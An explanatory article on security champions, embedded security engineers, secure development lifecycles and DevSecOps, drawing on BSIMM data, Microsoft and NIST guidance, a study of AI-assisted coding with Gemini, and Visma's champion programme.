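# Security champions and embedded security engineers in product and research teams

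## What are security champions and embedded security engineers, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A security champion is a member of a software team, usually a developer, who spends part of the week on the team's security and is the team's link to the company's security specialists. An embedded security engineer is a full-time security specialist who works day to day inside a product or research team. Companies use both roles to bring security work closer to the people who write the code. The roles are a response to an older arrangement, in which a separate security department examined software when it was nearly finished and approved or blocked it.

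### Review at the end

Under that arrangement, developers design and write a product, testers check that it works, and security staff review it shortly before release. They may read the code, run scanning tools over it, or attack a test copy as an outsider would. If they find a serious vulnerability (a fault that an attacker could exploit), the release waits until the developers fix it or a manager accepts the risk. Engineers call this stopping point a gate. In practice, the gate often let faults through. According to Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), teams ran whatever security tests they had time for, fixed the worst faults, and left some of the others as requirements for the next release.

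An advantage of this arrangement is that reviewers have no stake in shipping the work they check. But a company with several hundred developers may have only a handful of staff who can judge whether code is secure. Because every release has to pass through them, either teams wait for reviews or reviewers read the code less carefully.

Faults are also found late, when they are most expensive to fix. Suppose a team builds a web shop in which the browser sends the customer's account number, and the server never checks that the account belongs to the person who has logged in. Someone who reads the design in the second week can get this fixed by pointing it out. If a reviewer finds it just before launch, the team has to rework every page that touches an account. According to a 2023 report by Black Duck, which sells security testing tools and services, the industry recognized the problem about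 twenty years earlier. Companies had noticed how much last-minute testing was costing them, and they began to run automated code scanners sooner.

A late check can also miss serious faults without delaying anyone. Beckers, Martin and Ozmore (2019), writing for SAFECode, an industry association of software companies, describe a team at one member company that scanned its program once, at the end of the production cycle, and shipped it when it passed, although the scan was missing high-risk faults. After a champion joined, the team assessed its risks, chose better components and worked through more findings. Within a few months, it was looking for problems on its own initiative. The company is anonymous and the story comes from people who recommend champions, so it is only an illustration.

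There is also resentment between security staff and product teams. The same article opens with an unnamed product manager complaining that the security people "are smart but they're like helicopter parents", who tell everyone to work differently and then leave the team to sort out whatever they refused. In *You Really Need a Software Security Group*, the security consultant Gary McGraw describes network security staff complaining that developers wreck a well-run network with broken applications. Developers and the security department each say software security is the other's responsibility. McGraw calls this the "nobody problem" because nobody ends up doing the work.

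The problem McGraw described still exists. In *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) surveyed coders around the world about their workplaces and found gaps in secure practice, training and culture. They point out that an employer may announce that security comes first and still give developers little help with it.

### Who does what

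McGraw's remedy was a central team of specialists with the authority and money to look after software security across the company. The BSIMM reports call this a "software security group". All 130 firms in Black Duck's 2023 edition had one, ranging from a single person to 892 members, with a median of 8.5. Some of these teams mainly write policy and check that others follow it, some mainly provide testing and advice to product teams, and others coordinate specialists who work across the engineering departments.

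Champions are developers, testers or architects who know their own product well, have had some extra security training, and normally sit outside the security team. OWASP, a volunteer community that publishes free security guidance, describes them in its *Security Champions Guide* as a possible first point of contact for the security team. SAFECode's *Building Secure Software* (2019) argues for champions because they are with the product team every day, while a specialist from the central team has limited hours for any one product. Beckers and colleagues add that a champion can lead code and design reviews inside the team, make a named colleague responsible for running the testing tools, and take problems to the security team or management.

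Sources disagree about how much time the champion role takes. AppSec Santa's *Security Champions Guide* gives 10–20% of working hours as typical, while Beckers and colleagues want it to be a primary responsibility, ideally full-time or close to it. A champion working those longer hours is hard to distinguish from an embedded security engineer, except that the champion came to security from development and still belongs to the team. The part-time role is more clearly distinct from an embedded engineer's and costs less.

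The embedded security engineer brings more expertise and learns the product by working on it. Many companies protect a website with a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests resembling known attacks. Security engineers who know how an application should behave can help build defences into it, and Black Duck expects these to work better than generic filter rules. For example, if one customer of an online shop requested four hundred refunds in an hour, each request would look harmless to a filter, but an engineer who knows the refund process would think to set a limit.

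| Role | Who employs them | Time on security | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security champion | The development or research team | Part of the week, often 10–20% | Who in the team does which security task; can take disputes to the central team or to management |
| Embedded security engineer | The product organisation, or the central team, which lends them out | All of it | Security design and fixes, together with the team's engineers; power to stop a release varies by company |
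| Central security team | The company, in a corporate or engineering department | All of it | Company-wide policy and standards, and usually what a gate requires and who gets an exception |

The right-hand column describes common practice, but the division between roles varies by company. A company can have all three roles, and a champion often explains a team's habits to a security engineer who is new to the team.

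### How few specialists there are

The usual figures on staffing come from the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, a study that began in 2008 with nine firms. Black Duck (2026) reported 111 participants in the sixteenth edition, including banks, healthcare companies and software makers. Assessors interview each firm about its security programme and record which activities it performs, from a list that now has 128 entries. They count activities, not breaches or vulnerabilities, so a high score means that a firm does a lot of security work, but not necessarily that its software is hard to attack. The participants already have a security programme and chose to have it measured, so they are probably better staffed than most firms.

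In the first edition of BSIMM, the average firm had 1.13 central security staff for every 100 developers. By BSIMM14, in 2023, the average had risen to 3.87, though much of the increase comes from how the average is calculated.

| Edition | Firms | Central staff per 100 developers, average of the firms' ratios | Central staff per 100 developers, all firms pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSIMM1 | 9 | 1.13 | 0.54 |
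| BSIMM7 | 95 | 1.61 | 0.41 |
| BSIMM10 | 122 | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| BSIMM12 | 128 | 2.59 | 0.71 |
| BSIMM13 | 130 | 3.01 | 0.82 |
| BSIMM14 | 130 | 3.87 | 1.33 |

The third column follows Black Duck's method, which averages the firms' individual ratios. A firm with 25 developers and three specialists has a ratio of 12 per 100, which counts as much toward the average as the ratio of a bank with 10,000 developers. The last column uses Black Duck's totals to divide all the central staff in the study by all the developers, and this ratio fell for a decade before rising.

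Some of the recent rise comes from a change in which firms took part. Between BSIMM13 and BSIMM14, 23 firms left and 23 joined, and the number of developers in the study fell by about 141,000. A single firm employed 892 of the 3,572 central staff in BSIMM14, a quarter of the total. The median firm in BSIMM14 had 1.38 specialists per 100 developers, but among firms with 700 developers or more the median was 0.69, or one specialist for about 145 developers. Staffing has probably improved since 2009, but a large company still cannot expect its central team to read everything its developers write.

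(The starting point is itself a little soft. Black Duck gives 1.13 for the first nine firms, while McGraw gave the same figure for a later group of 26. "About one in a hundred" is as precise as it gets.)

Black Duck's announcements of the two later editions give no comparable ratio. For BSIMM15, Black Duck (2025) cited 11,100 security professionals and 270,000 developers at 121 organisations, which would make 4.1 per 100 developers. But BSIMM14 gave the same rounded totals for its 130 firms, and its 11,100 included about 3,600 central staff and 7,500 champions, so the figure can't be used as a count of central specialists. The BSIMM16 announcement gives 223,700 developers but no figure for security staff, so 3.87 is still the latest published average.

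That figure is now three years old, and the work has changed since. Black Duck argues that AI tools write code faster than people can review it, so companies must automate their checks. Black Duck sells automated checks and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, if each developer ships more code, a ratio of specialists to developers understates how much each specialist has to cover.

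Champions can narrow the security staffing gap but not close it. BSIMM14 counted 7,427 champions, twice the number of central security staff. If they gave 10–20% of their time, they would add the equivalent of roughly 740 to 1,490 full-time people, or between a fifth and two fifths of the central teams' capacity. The stronger argument for champions is that they are present when the team settles a design.

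### Where the idea came from

Management researchers have used the word "champion" since the 1960s for an employee who pushes a new idea through a reluctant organisation. In software security the idea also has a practical background, because a small central team can struggle to support many products, as Microsoft found. Around 2000 the company had a small group called the Secure Windows Initiative. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) described it as essentially a central consulting team for many products. In CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, a security manager, explained that the group ran training and helped developers review their code and designs. One veteran of the group recalls in *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (Gupta, 2022) that working closely with individual teams went well but "simply wasn't scalable".

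In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo that made trustworthy computing the company's highest priority. Microsoft then halted Windows development for February and March to work on security. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner recalled that the effort was chaotic and that the security staff were only one step ahead of the developers. A meeting with senior leaders in 2004 led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security tasks for each stage of building software. According to Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10*, it was meant to catch faults early instead of adding security at the end.

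Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* reports that, even with the lifecycle in place, the security team has to be available for frequent contact while a product team designs and develops its product. A small central group can do that for a few products, but for hundreds it needs people inside the product teams.

Many firms already had developers, architects and others who promoted software security without belonging to the central security team. In *BSIMM2*, a study of thirty companies, McGraw, Chess and colleagues called this group the "satellite". The average satellite had about 40 members but the median was 11, so a few large satellites raised the average. The median for central teams was 13. McGraw thought at the time that satellites were less common and less important than central teams.

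Later BSIMM reports use "satellite" and "security champions" for the same group, which grew from 710 people in the first edition to 7,427 in the fourteenth. The fifteenth edition's scorecard, in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, lists 67 of 121 firms as creating or expanding a group of champions and 109 as running security checkpoints during development. At least 55 of the 67 firms with champions therefore also run checkpoints.

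## How do secure development lifecycles and DevSecOps divide security work?

A secure development lifecycle assigns security tasks, and someone responsible for them, to each stage of a project, from planning to repairs after release. DevSecOps keeps most of those tasks but uses automated tools to do much of the checking every time a developer changes the code. In both, the product team does most of the security work and the central security team sets the rules, but they differ in how much of the finished product a specialist reviews.

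Two published documents show the division in detail. One is Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which the company described in a 2005 paper and has updated since. The other is the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. NIST published version 1.1 in 2022 as Special Publication 800-218. It lists recommended practices with optional examples, and companies choose what fits their risks and budget. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, proposed adding practices on continual improvement and reliable updates, but in April 2026 the project page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still gave version 1.1 as the final one. (NIST also has a supplement for companies that develop AI models.)

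### The stages of a lifecycle

Microsoft attaches mandatory checks to every stage from requirements to release. NIST leaves each company to decide where its gates go.

| Stage | Who does the work | Gate at Microsoft today | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The development team | Mandatory check and approval | Written requirements, and a process for exceptions |
| Design | The development team, which builds a threat model | Review of the threat model before release | Review by a qualified outsider to the design, an automated check, or both |
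| Coding | Developers, using tools the company provides | Automated checks when they submit code | Coding rules suited to the language and product |
| Testing | Automated tools and a reviewer other than the author | The author must fix any problem and resubmit | The company decides which tests and reviews to use |
| Release | The development team | All required tests and reviews, then release in steps | A leader or leadership team accountable for releases |
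| Response | Product and security staff | None, because customers already have the software | A decision on each vulnerability, according to its risk |

At the requirements stage, the team writes down what the software must protect. For the web shop described earlier, one requirement would be that customers can see only their own orders. In 2005, a product team at Microsoft began by asking the central team for a security adviser, or "security buddy". The adviser's job was to review the team's plans, tell it which conditions its product would have to meet, help developers solve their own problems, and warn the team's managers if the security work fell behind. The adviser belonged to the central team but stayed with the project until release. In Microsoft's current lifecycle, development teams define the requirements themselves, based on the type of data, known threats, regulations and earlier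 incidents.

NIST also recommends periodically reviewing exceptions. Without these reviews, a waiver that a manager signs to meet one deadline can stay in force for years.

Threat modelling happens at the design stage. The team draws a diagram of the product's parts and the data that passes between them, then asks what an attacker could do at each point, how serious that would be, and what would prevent it. The answers become new requirements. In the web shop, the team would ask what happens if a customer changes the account number that the browser sends to the server.

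The product team does the threat modelling. NIST suggests training team members to do it, "security champions, in particular", or having them work with an expert. In 2005 Microsoft's central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the lifecycle, based on staff opinion rather than measurement. Its value would be hard to measure because bug counts don't include the faults it prevents.

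While writing code, developers follow rules such as checking all input and avoiding functions known to cause faults. Microsoft gives them compilers and development environments with built-in security checks. NIST suggests that developers also review their own code, but only in addition to a review by someone else.

Testing combines people and tools. At Microsoft, someone other than the author reviews each piece of code, partly so that no single employee can slip something harmful into a product. Automated tools look for insecure code and settings, and some feed the program malformed data to see whether it breaks (fuzz testing). Microsoft also has internal and outside testers attack its online services. In the 2005 paper, Lipner and Howard warned against relying on such attacks to find faults. They argued that if an attack test shortly before release found many faults, the earlier stages had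 failed, and the team should return to them as well as fix the faults.

The 2005 lifecycle then had a Final Security Review, two to six months before the product was complete. The central team gave the product team a questionnaire, interviewed its members, and rechecked bugs that developers had dismissed as harmless. It also checked whether the product could withstand attacks that had recently worked against similar software. For a major version, the reviewers attacked the product themselves, sometimes with outside help. Software under the lifecycle could not ship without this review, but Microsoft did not treat it as a simple pass or fail. The review also gave senior managers a picture of how well the product would stand up to attack.

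Today Microsoft releases an approved build in stages, called "rings". It goes first to the team that made it, then to all Microsoft employees, then to customers who have opted for early releases, and finally to everyone. If the checks missed a problem, it may show up before most customers have the new version.

Microsoft's early results were encouraging but limited. Windows Server 2003 was the company's first operating system to go through most of the lifecycle. In the two years after its release, Microsoft issued one security bulletin for its web server, for a flaw in a component that was not installed by default. The final review had also led Microsoft to change the product's default settings, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better code.

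### From one final review to many small checks

Microsoft's current lifecycle has ten practices, which do not include a final security review. Microsoft's *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) Practices* relates them to designing, coding, building and running software. Several continue the work of 2005: setting standards and measuring against them, threat modelling, testing, training, and monitoring and response. Two others are to use proven security features and languages, and to set encryption standards.

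The remaining three cover the software a company gets from outside, the systems its developers work on, and the platform the product runs on. An attacker who alters a widely used library or breaks into the system that builds the product can insert harmful code before release. Reviewers who read only the company's own code may miss it.

The timing of security work has changed too. Windows Server 2003 came out about three years after Windows 2000, so Microsoft could set aside months for a security review. A team that updates an online service several times a day can't pause that long between releases. Microsoft (2024) now calls its process "continuous SDL".

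Gates have therefore become smaller and more frequent. Each change has to pass review by a colleague and a set of automated checks. A company that works this way can lose the review of the whole product by a specialist from outside the team, which is one argument for keeping a separate gate for some decisions.

### One change in a DevSecOps pipeline

DevSecOps adds automated security checks to DevOps, a way of working in which the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility and release small changes often. Developers add their work to a shared copy of the code, usually every day. A fixed series of automated steps, called the pipeline, then builds each change, tests it and runs the security checks. Depending on the company, the new version goes live either when a person decides to release it or as soon as it passes every check.

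Suppose a developer at the web shop builds a page where customers can search for and download their invoices. While testing it, the developer pastes the password for the invoice database into the code. When the developer submits the change, a credential scanner detects text that looks like a password or access key and blocks the change. The developer then moves the password to a protected store. If an earlier version with the password has already reached the shared code, the company also has to change the password, because anyone with access to the code can still find the old version in its history.

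A static analysis tool then examines the code without running it and flags a line that puts the customer's search text directly into a database command. An attacker could type their own commands into the search box, a flaw called SQL injection. The developer switches to a standard function that treats the text only as data.

A dependency check then compares the outside libraries in the change with lists of known vulnerabilities. The library that produces the PDF invoices is on one of the lists, so the developer moves to a newer version.

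The change also includes a settings file that creates online storage for the invoices, and the developer has left the storage open to anyone with the address. The central security team has written a small program that rejects public storage for customer data. A rule written this way is called "policy as code". With an ordinary written policy, somebody would have to remember the rule and check the settings by hand.

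A secure default would have prevented the mistake earlier. If the company's standard storage template is private, the developer gets private storage without thinking about it and has to do extra work to make it public. NIST recommends keeping approved components and safe configurations ready for developers to use. But someone has to maintain them, and they need to be convenient enough that teams don't build their own.

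The change has now passed all the automated checks, and a colleague is reading it. It still has a serious fault that lets any logged-in customer download any invoice by changing the invoice number. A conventional scanner is unlikely to catch this, because the code works as written and the scanner has no information about who should see which invoice. The colleague may notice it. With a threat model, the team would probably have considered who should have access to each invoice before building the page.

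In this arrangement, the central team chooses the tools and writes the rules once for everyone. Developers fix what the tools find. People in the product team remain responsible for questions that depend on knowing the product, but they may not have the training to ask them.

### Why developers ignore a noisy scanner

Static analysis tools also flag safe code. Because most changes contain no vulnerability, even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms.

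Take an imaginary company whose developers submit 2,000 changes a month, 20 of which contain a vulnerability. The scanner flags 80% of the vulnerable changes and 10% of the harmless ones:

- Real alerts: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- False alarms: 0.10 × 1,980 = 198
- Share of alerts that are real: 16 ÷ (16 + 198) ≈ 7%

If each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, developers spend about 54 hours a month on alerts, including nearly 50 on false alarms. Many developers never see the scanner find a real flaw. Someone who investigates ten alerts has a 46% chance that all ten are false (0.925 multiplied by itself ten times), and could understandably stop reading alerts carefully after that.

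Suppose developers start closing alerts after a glance, and dismiss half of the real ones along with the false ones. The company might then do better with a less sensitive scanner. The security team could switch off the noisiest rules, so that the tool flags only 1% of harmless changes but catches only 60% of vulnerable ones.

| | Noisy scanner, alerts read carefully | Noisy scanner, alerts skimmed | Quieter scanner, alerts read carefully |
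|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| False alarms | 198 | 198 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed, out of 20 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

These numbers are invented, and a company would need its own figures to know whether the trade is worthwhile. A more sensitive scanner would not solve the problem. If it caught all 20 vulnerabilities but still flagged 10% of harmless changes, only 9% of its alerts would be real.

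False alarms are more disruptive when each alert blocks the change. In the example, 198 harmless changes a month would have to wait for someone to clear them. A company can limit these delays by letting only its most reliable checks block a change and showing other results as warnings.

### What the research says about adopting DevSecOps

*Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (Rajapakse, Zahedi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 54 peer-reviewed studies published between 2011 and June 2020. It groups 21 challenges and 31 proposed solutions into tools, practices, infrastructure and people. By a count of the studies listed, 25 report problems with tools and 20 with practices, but only 9 with people. The researchers note that people are critical to adoption but less studied.

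Three of the studies report false alarms. Others report that scans are too slow for teams that release often, or that someone has to build and configure the program before a test can run. Teams also struggle to choose among the many tools and to connect them. The pipeline can be a weak point too, because an attacker who gets into it may be able to release code to production, and in some teams everyone has the same access to it.

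Some security work has proved hard to automate, including threat modelling, risk management and parts of regulatory compliance. This work needs human judgement, which takes time that a team with daily releases may not have. DevSecOps is even harder to adopt where systems can't take new code several times a day, such as a hospital device or a network cut off from the internet.

The problems between people resemble the ones that led companies to try champions. Developers felt that security staff judged their work and took away their autonomy. Several years into DevSecOps, one developer still told researchers that "nobody wants to take responsibility for security because it adds nothing", which is McGraw's "nobody problem".

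To deal with noisy, slow scanners, the studies propose adjusting the tool to the project and excluding code that never reaches customers. Some suggest tools that combine static analysis with tests on the running program. For compliance, companies can turn written standards into automated tests. Researchers disagree about how to address the skills shortage. Some want better security education for developers. One group argues that there will never be enough people with the necessary skills, so companies should simplify the tasks until ordinary developers can manage them, an approach that secure defaults fit well.

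The review is a good guide to which problems occur, but not to how common they are or which remedy works best. Many of the remedies are proposals, and Rajapakse and colleagues matched them to problems partly through their own interpretation.

More recent evidence suggests that companies are adopting some of these ideas. In its sixteenth BSIMM study, Black Duck reported that the number of firms setting up standard technology stacks rose by more than 40%, which would reduce the variety of tools a security team has to support. It also found that 29% more organisations offered security expertise through open collaboration channels, and said that short lessons during the work were replacing courses lasting several days. Black Duck's announcement doesn't give the number of firms behind these changes, so a 40% rise could mean an increase from 10 firms to 14 or from 50 to 70. It also doesn't show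 whether the changes worked.

### What AI-written code changes

AI tools are now part of ordinary development. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers which AI tools they commonly used, and only one answered "none". If these tools doubled the imaginary company's output to 4,000 changes a month, with the same proportion of faults, noisy scanner and reviewers, it would have 428 alerts to investigate, which would take 107 hours. A colleague who used to spend half an hour on each review would have 15 minutes, unless the company found more reviewers.

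Developers may also know AI-generated code less well than code they wrote themselves. When a scanner flags a line, the person who wrote it can often tell quickly whether the alert is false because they remember what the line is for. A developer who has accepted 300 lines from an AI model may first have to work out the line's purpose or ask the model.

AI-written code also makes it less clear who counts as the author. Microsoft requires code to be reviewed by someone other than the engineer who developed it. If a developer asks an AI model for a change and then approves it, only one person has looked at the code, and that person wants the feature finished. A manager could still argue that the author and the reviewer are different. The safer reading is that the developer is the author and a colleague has to review the change, although this puts the most work on reviewers.

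An AI model could also do the second review. NIST already accepts an automated process in place of an independent person for design reviews. However, a model that reviews its own code may miss the same problems it missed when writing it.

#### The Gemini experiment

Jost and colleagues tested how AI help affects the code that developers submit. They recruited freelancers and other developers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and paid them $60 each. Participants built a small Python web application where users could register, log in, and add or delete website links. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version, with 53 people in each. The researchers asked all participants to pay attention to security.

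Two researchers examined each program for five common weaknesses and gave a point for each one it avoided. They also ran two automated scanners to catch anything they had missed. The analysis covers the 138 programs that worked.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Average security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
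| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in other users' browsers) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site triggers actions in a user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The groups using Gemini scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077 across the three groups). The sample was too small to detect a modest effect reliably, so the result is compatible with Gemini making no difference or helping a little. There was no sign that Gemini made the code less secure. Jost and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with other AI tools, which had mixed results. Developers with AI help wrote less secure code in one experiment, differed little from those without it in another, and did better on the harder task in a third.

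More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives two figures. About five more years of experience was associated with 43% higher odds of avoiding a weakness according to one passage, and 23% higher odds according to the results table. Experience explains only a small part of the differences between participants (its correlation with the security score is 0.2).

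Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience. That may well be right, but they didn't test whether experience mattered less for people who had Gemini. Among participants without a security background, the average score was 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with the paid version of Gemini. Among those with a security background, it was 1.81 and 2.00. Each group had only about 20 to 30 people, so the pattern could be due to chance. One participant who used the free version said they didn't know enough about security to tell whether Gemini's code was insecure.

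The most useful result for a security team may be that AI hardly changed how common some weaknesses were. Almost every program was open to cross-site request forgery, with or without AI. Participants used Flask, a Python web framework with no built-in protection against it, whereas Django, another Python framework, turns protection on by default. A company that gives its developers a template with the protection built in could remove most of this problem, whether a person or an AI writes the code.

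The experiment covered one small program, written from scratch with no colleague to review it, and newer models have since surpassed the version of Gemini that participants used. It provides little evidence about a large company's pipeline, where reviewers as well as authors are under pressure.

#### How companies are adjusting

Companies have begun to adapt their security checks to AI. Microsoft (2026) is extending its lifecycle to cover security risks specific to AI, and also uses it to govern AI-assisted engineering work. Among the 111 firms in BSIMM16, Black Duck reported a 12% increase in the use of risk rankings to decide where AI-generated code is safe to deploy. The use of custom rules to catch faults typical of AI-written code rose by 10%, as did the use of attack intelligence to track new AI vulnerabilities. These figures have the same weakness as the others in the announcement,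 since a 10% rise from a low starting point may represent only one or two firms.

Risk ranking is a sensible response to a shortage of reviewers. The web shop could let AI-written changes to its product descriptions go live after automated checks and a quick look from a colleague, and require a security specialist to read any change to payments or logins. Somebody still has to decide which parts of the product are risky, and a team could easily get that wrong, as the invoice page example shows. BSIMM16's announcement has no figures on how many changes each reviewer handles or how long they spend on each. A company would need to collect those figures itself to know whether its reviewers are still reading the code.

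## How does a network of security champions work?

A champion network consists of the champions in a company's teams and the central security staff who train them, meet with them and take over problems they can't solve. Automated checks can't answer some questions, such as which customers should be able to open an invoice, because the answers require knowledge of the product. The network is meant to give every team someone who will ask these questions. Most of the work of running it is finding suitable people, protecting their time and keeping them interested.

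### Setting up the network

OWASP's *Security Champions Playbook* has six steps: identify the teams, define the role, nominate champions, set up communication channels, build a knowledge base and maintain interest. Somebody senior first has to agree that developers may spend working hours on security instead of features.

In OWASP's *Waypoints and Pitfalls for R&D Organizations*, an engineering leader who has run a network for five years advises organisers to stay in informal contact with the executives who approved it, because they are busy and may forget about it. Executive approval wasn't enough, because a project manager who had never understood the champion's role complained that the work was getting in the way of a project. The managers who plan a champion's week need to know about the arrangement too. *Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, 2023) describes champions at a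 large e-commerce company who felt that neither management nor the security experts backed them.

The organiser then decides which teams need a champion, which is not always obvious. The same engineering leader at first saw little reason to recruit from a chemical research department. But the department's laboratory equipment depended on sophisticated software and network connections, so the company recruited champions there and trained them in network security.

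Most programmes look for interest rather than expertise. The UK Health Security Agency requires each of its delivery teams to nominate at least one champion, but doesn't expect champions to be security experts (*Security champions*). Obedience is also a poor criterion. Becker (2017) examined how employees regard security policy and concluded that a company that invests only in people who follow policy rigidly misses a chance to improve the policy. Someone who keeps working around a rule may be able to explain why it doesn't fit their part of the business.

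Champions need a fixed amount of time. OWASP recommends a set number of hours a week in its maturity model, a scheme that companies use to assess their own security programmes. A champion given 10% of a 40-hour week would have four hours, and a two-hour weekly meeting would leave only two for the team's own work. Microsoft advises managers to write the security work into the champion's annual goals, because people rewarded only for speed will put security second.

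Training can start small. The engineering leader first asked champions only to diagram how data moved through their team's systems and classify its sensitivity. The teams found the diagrams useful for their own work, which made the champions more welcome. Once most teams had a diagram, the champions learned to run basic security tests, build security features and watch for signs of an attack. Managers who had fully supported the programme became lukewarm when it began to include security features, until the leader showed how the features would help their teams' business. Menges, Hielscher and colleagues (2023) evaluated a workshop that trained apprentices as champions in *Caring Not Scaring*, and concluded that an organisation has to prepare for its champions and support them, as well as give them suitable training.

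Champions also need somewhere to take a problem that their own team won't deal with. Suppose the web shop's champion discovers that customers can download each other's invoices, but the product manager wants to launch anyway. The champion can go to the central team, which can ask a senior manager either to delay the launch or to accept the risk in writing. Otherwise, the champion has to keep arguing with a colleague who may outrank them. At the Norwegian energy company Equinor, champions who get too little time for security can ask the central team to explain the risks to their colleagues, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

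*Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* (2026), a blog post from the research and advisory firm Forrester, recommends asking champions what rewards they want before spending money on points and prizes. Many would rather have training, public credit for their work or access to senior leaders.

Eventually champions change jobs, lose interest or become too busy. Equinor has a form for those who want to leave and, in *Offboarding for Security Champions*, asks them to send any interested successor to the onboarding material. If 15 out of 100 champions leave each year and it takes three months to find and train each replacement, about four teams will be without a working champion at any time. OWASP warns that some programmes do well at first and then fail because of staff changes or budget pressure.

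### What champions do, and what they shouldn't be asked to do

The tasks vary between companies, but four are common. The table shows what each might look like for the champion of the team building the web shop's invoice page.

| Task | What the champion does | What other people do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Gets the team together before it builds the page, draws where the invoices will be and asks who could reach them | The whole team works out the answers and builds the protection |
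| Sorting scanner findings | Goes through the alerts, closes the false ones with a reason and passes on the real ones | Developers fix their own code, and the central team adjusts noisy rules |
| Answering questions | Tells a colleague which login component the company supports | A specialist answers unusual questions, such as how to design a new encryption scheme |
| Raising risks | Tells the product manager that customers can open each other's invoices, and goes to the central team if nothing changes | A manager with the authority to do so decides whether to accept the risk |

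A champion doesn't need much experience to start. Bouvet, a Norwegian IT consultancy, suggests a threat modelling exercise as a first step, even for a champion who knows nothing about the method. Bouvet's *The Security Champion Role* warns that champions who don't involve their team often achieve less than they hoped.

Champions should also report problems back to the central team. In *Security Champion*, a page in the staff handbook of the Swiss IT company VSHN, champions raise issues "in both directions". If the web shop's storage template is so awkward that three teams have built their own, the central team is more likely to learn this from a champion than from a scanner.

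Companies differ on how much responsibility goes with the role. Equinor tells its champions that the entire team is responsible for the security of its applications and that champions have no extra responsibility. The Norwegian power company Å Energi calls its champions the development team's security experts and makes them responsible for organising threat modelling and security testing, but requires only an interest in security to sign up. That can work if the training is good, but otherwise everyone relies on a developer with a few days' instruction, and colleagues may stop looking for problems themselves.

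Champions can also overstep. At the R&D organisation, an eager champion helped to run a simulated attack on another team's application without that team's permission or proper training. It did no significant damage, but the programme's leader had to explain it to several worried managers, and then added training on how to run such tests. A company can avoid this by telling champions at the start which systems they may test and whom they must ask.

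Rajapakse and colleagues reviewed the research on DevSecOps and found several studies that stressed the importance of champions, but the role of champions in security decisions was still unclear. The safest division is probably for champions to make recommendations and for someone outside the team to grant exceptions, because a champion who could waive a requirement for their own team would be under pressure from the colleagues they work with every day.

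The role also tends to grow. A champion who begins by sorting alerts may soon be filling in compliance forms, answering customers' security questionnaires and training new employees, all in the same four hours a week. Forrester recommends starting with a narrow set of tasks, agreeing on how much time those tasks need and reviewing the workload once or twice a year.

### Visma's network of about 300 teams

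The most detailed accounts of a champion network come from Visma, a business software company with headquarters in Norway. In 2020 it was a federation of about 145 companies with more than 11,000 employees. Iovan, Cruzes and Johansen (2020), in *Empowerment of Security Engineers through Security Chartering in Visma*, describe the programme from the inside. Iovan and Johansen worked at Visma, and Cruzes worked at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. (Visma called its champions "security engineers", although the role was part-time.)

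Visma had about 300 self-managing development teams. Each was responsible for its own service from start to finish, including security, though some might have nobody who knew much about security. When the central team tried to direct security entirely from above, the teams' procedures became more alike, but behaviour changed in only some teams. Visma kept central policies and gates, and asked each team to choose at least one champion to help it make its own security decisions.

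The idea was that champions know how their teams work, so they can fit the company's requirements to each team. Visma expected this approach to take longer. Iovan and colleagues thought that orders from above got faster results, but that no single set of activities suited every team. Some teams were keen to experiment with security, and the central team had to make sure they also did the less interesting parts. Fixed rules better suited teams that were overloaded and resisted change.

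New champions started by filling in a long questionnaire about their product's security, with guidance from the central team. The questionnaire also served as training, because it introduced many ideas that were new to developers. Champions could then join an online meeting every two weeks and a Slack channel. Visma also ran one-day courses each year, with a morning on common web vulnerabilities and an afternoon of hacking exercises.

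Champions generally had 20% of their working time for security. They completed security assessments, added scanning tools to their team's pipeline, and checked vulnerabilities reported by Visma's own testers or by outsiders rewarded for finding them. Some larger teams divided the work among several champions. In some small teams, the champion was a developer who already had several other roles.

#### What the champions said in 2019

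Between July and October 2019, Visma held nine two-hour discussions with a total of 78 people. It chose teams from the four places where it had the most champions, and ran separate sessions for champions and developers.

Only some of the champions said they had enough time. Teams in which the champion or the manager had the authority to put security work first scored higher on Visma's security maturity index, partly because the index gives a team penalty points when it doesn't carry out a prescribed activity. The scores suggest that champions with authority got more of the prescribed work done, but don't measure whether the products were harder to attack.

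Although there were several channels for communication, few people took an active part in the fortnightly meeting or on Slack, and most of the information in the meeting came from the central team. Many champions didn't see themselves as part of Visma's security workforce, and some felt they only carried out policies made elsewhere. Participants also disagreed about the role. Some thought the champion should do all of a team's security work, while others thought the champion should organise it and everyone should contribute.

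Almost all participants wanted better training. The basic course was popular, but participants asked for more advanced material, courses for different roles, and more chances to hear about security breaches in other teams.

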